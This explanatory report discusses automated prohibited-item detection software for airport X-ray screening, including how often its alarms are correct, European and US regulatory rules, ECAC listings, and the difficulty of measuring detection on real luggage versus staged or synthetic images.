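For both detectors, the share of alarms that are correct is far below 30%, the level at which screeners ignored half the correct alarms on difficult explosives. If screeners also ignored half the correct alarms here, Faster R-CNN's alarms would lead them to four firearms instead of eight, no more than RetinaNet's would if they followed every alarm. Screeners would probably ignore a smaller share of correct alarms on firearms, and they would also find some items without an alarm.

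False alarms on the remaining 97,990 bags would further lower the share of correct alarms. If the detector flagged only 1% of these bags, it would raise another 980 false alarms, and about 0.7% of all alarms would be correct. The assumed rate of ten firearms per 100,000 bags is also high, since the US rate for 2019 was less than one per 100,000 passengers.

Airports run covert tests and project images of prohibited items into the X-ray images of real bags. According to Huegli and colleagues, these practices raise the share of bags that appear to contain a prohibited item to about 2–4%. If the detector also analyses the projected images, screeners will see more correct alarms and may trust it more.

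### What regulators have approved

European rules allow prohibited-item software to clear some cabin bags without a screener viewing the image. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023), a screener must view every image from ordinary X-ray equipment. On equipment that detects explosives automatically, either a screener must view each image or prohibited-item software must analyse it. A screener must resolve every alarm the software raises. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Implementing Regulation amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2025), a draft amendment, does not change these rules.

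In the example above, screeners who view every image may find some of the firearms that the detector misses. If they view only images with alarms, they look at about 1,200 images instead of 100,000, but they cannot correct a miss. A detector that decides which images screeners view therefore needs a higher detection rate than one that only advises them.

The rule for explosives alarms is stricter and close to the one the Swiss researchers recommend. Staff must screen the bag again by another method, unless the equipment was installed before July 2023 and is used without prohibited-item software. In that case, a screener may resolve the alarm and needs another method only if an article remains unclear.

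The regulation sets three standards for prohibited-item software but leaves the detailed requirements to a separate decision, so its text gives no minimum detection rate. The US rules have a similar structure. According to GAO's *TSA Should Ensure Screening Technologies Continue to Meet Detection Requirements after Deployment* (2019), detection standards specify the items that equipment must detect, the minimum detection rate, and the maximum false alarm rate.

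The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC) coordinates laboratory tests against the European standards. ECAC (2026) listed two developers' systems in its July update, both at Standard 1: SeeTrue's software on Analogic and Rapiscan scanners, and Smiths Detection's software on its own scanners. Each entry specifies the scanner model, algorithm version and tray type.

ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* explains that the results apply only to those configurations. This limit is sensible because some detectors' scores fall considerably when the scanner changes. The listing therefore provides little evidence about the detectors in most published research. The listed scanners use computed tomography (CT), which builds a 3D volume, while most research detectors work on flat colour images.

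A listing makes equipment eligible for the "EU Stamp" that new prohibited-item software needs before installation, but it is not an approval. National authorities decide what their airports may use. The headline *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* (Bielby, 2026) is misleading, since ECAC states that its evaluation is neither an approval nor a certification.

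The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) joined the ECAC programme in June 2025. The United States presented ICAO's *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Use Cases for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2026) to a regional meeting of the UN's aviation agency. The paper describes TSA's detection software as allowing officers to "focus on alarmed bags" and supporting their expertise without replacing it. That wording leaves open whether an officer still looks at every image. Pack (2026), in *Smiths Detection CT software achieves TSA Level 2AB certification*, reports a US certification for prohibited-item software, but the announcement came from the manufacturer.

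Canada is at an earlier stage. *Beyond the Checkpoint* (2026), an update from CATSA, the country's airport screening authority, describes laboratory tests of a mode in which officers review only images with an alarm for an explosive or prohibited item. CATSA has also begun formal discussions with the transport ministry about detection requirements and how to approve algorithms.

### Staged bags and real luggage

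A laboratory test needs known items in known bags, so its images may differ from those at a checkpoint. Sigman and colleagues' detector apparently learned to distinguish the two kinds of image, but their published scores don't measure how much performance changes on real luggage.

For the 2025 screener experiment, researchers merged separately recorded prohibited items into some images of real bags from several airports, which preserved the clutter of ordinary luggage. But 24% of the images contained a prohibited item, a far higher share than at a checkpoint, and Huegli and colleagues expect misplaced alarms to do more harm when targets are rarer.

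The alarms were artificial too. The researchers placed them by hand to match realistic error rates, so the experiment can't show whether people and software tend to miss the same items. The benefit of combining them depends on this, as it does with two detectors. For example, a screener alone might find 80% of certain items and the software 75%. If staff search every bag that either flags, they find 95% of the items when the misses are independent, but only 80% when the software finds nothing the screener missed.

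Tests in working lanes measure false alarms much better than missed items. In December 2025, CATSA began collecting data at Toronto Pearson airport with prohibited-item software on a multi-view X-ray scanner, and it is reviewing the data to assess detection and false alarms. With 10,000 harmless bags, an airport could estimate a false-alarm rate of 5% to within about 0.4 percentage points.

Measuring a detection rate of 81% to within 5 points would take about 240 firearms. That means screening 2.4 million bags at a rate of 10 firearms per 100,000 bags, or more than 50 million passengers at the 2019 US rate. Staff would also have to search every bag thoroughly to know what the software had missed. In practice, a checkpoint trial has to add test items or projected images to measure detection.

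TSA is exploring synthetic images for training and testing, including images based on the scanner's physics. Synthetic images can show rare items in many kinds of bags and let testers repeat an experiment exactly. According to the ICAO paper, TSA and its parent department are also developing tests of whether algorithms respond to threats or to irrelevant details. Such tests could catch the problem that Sigman and colleagues found.

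Synthetic test images carry a similar risk if the same program also produced the training images. A detector could score well by recognizing artifacts of that program rather than the threats themselves. Testers could check for this by scanning some of the same items in real bags and comparing the detector's results on the real and synthetic images.
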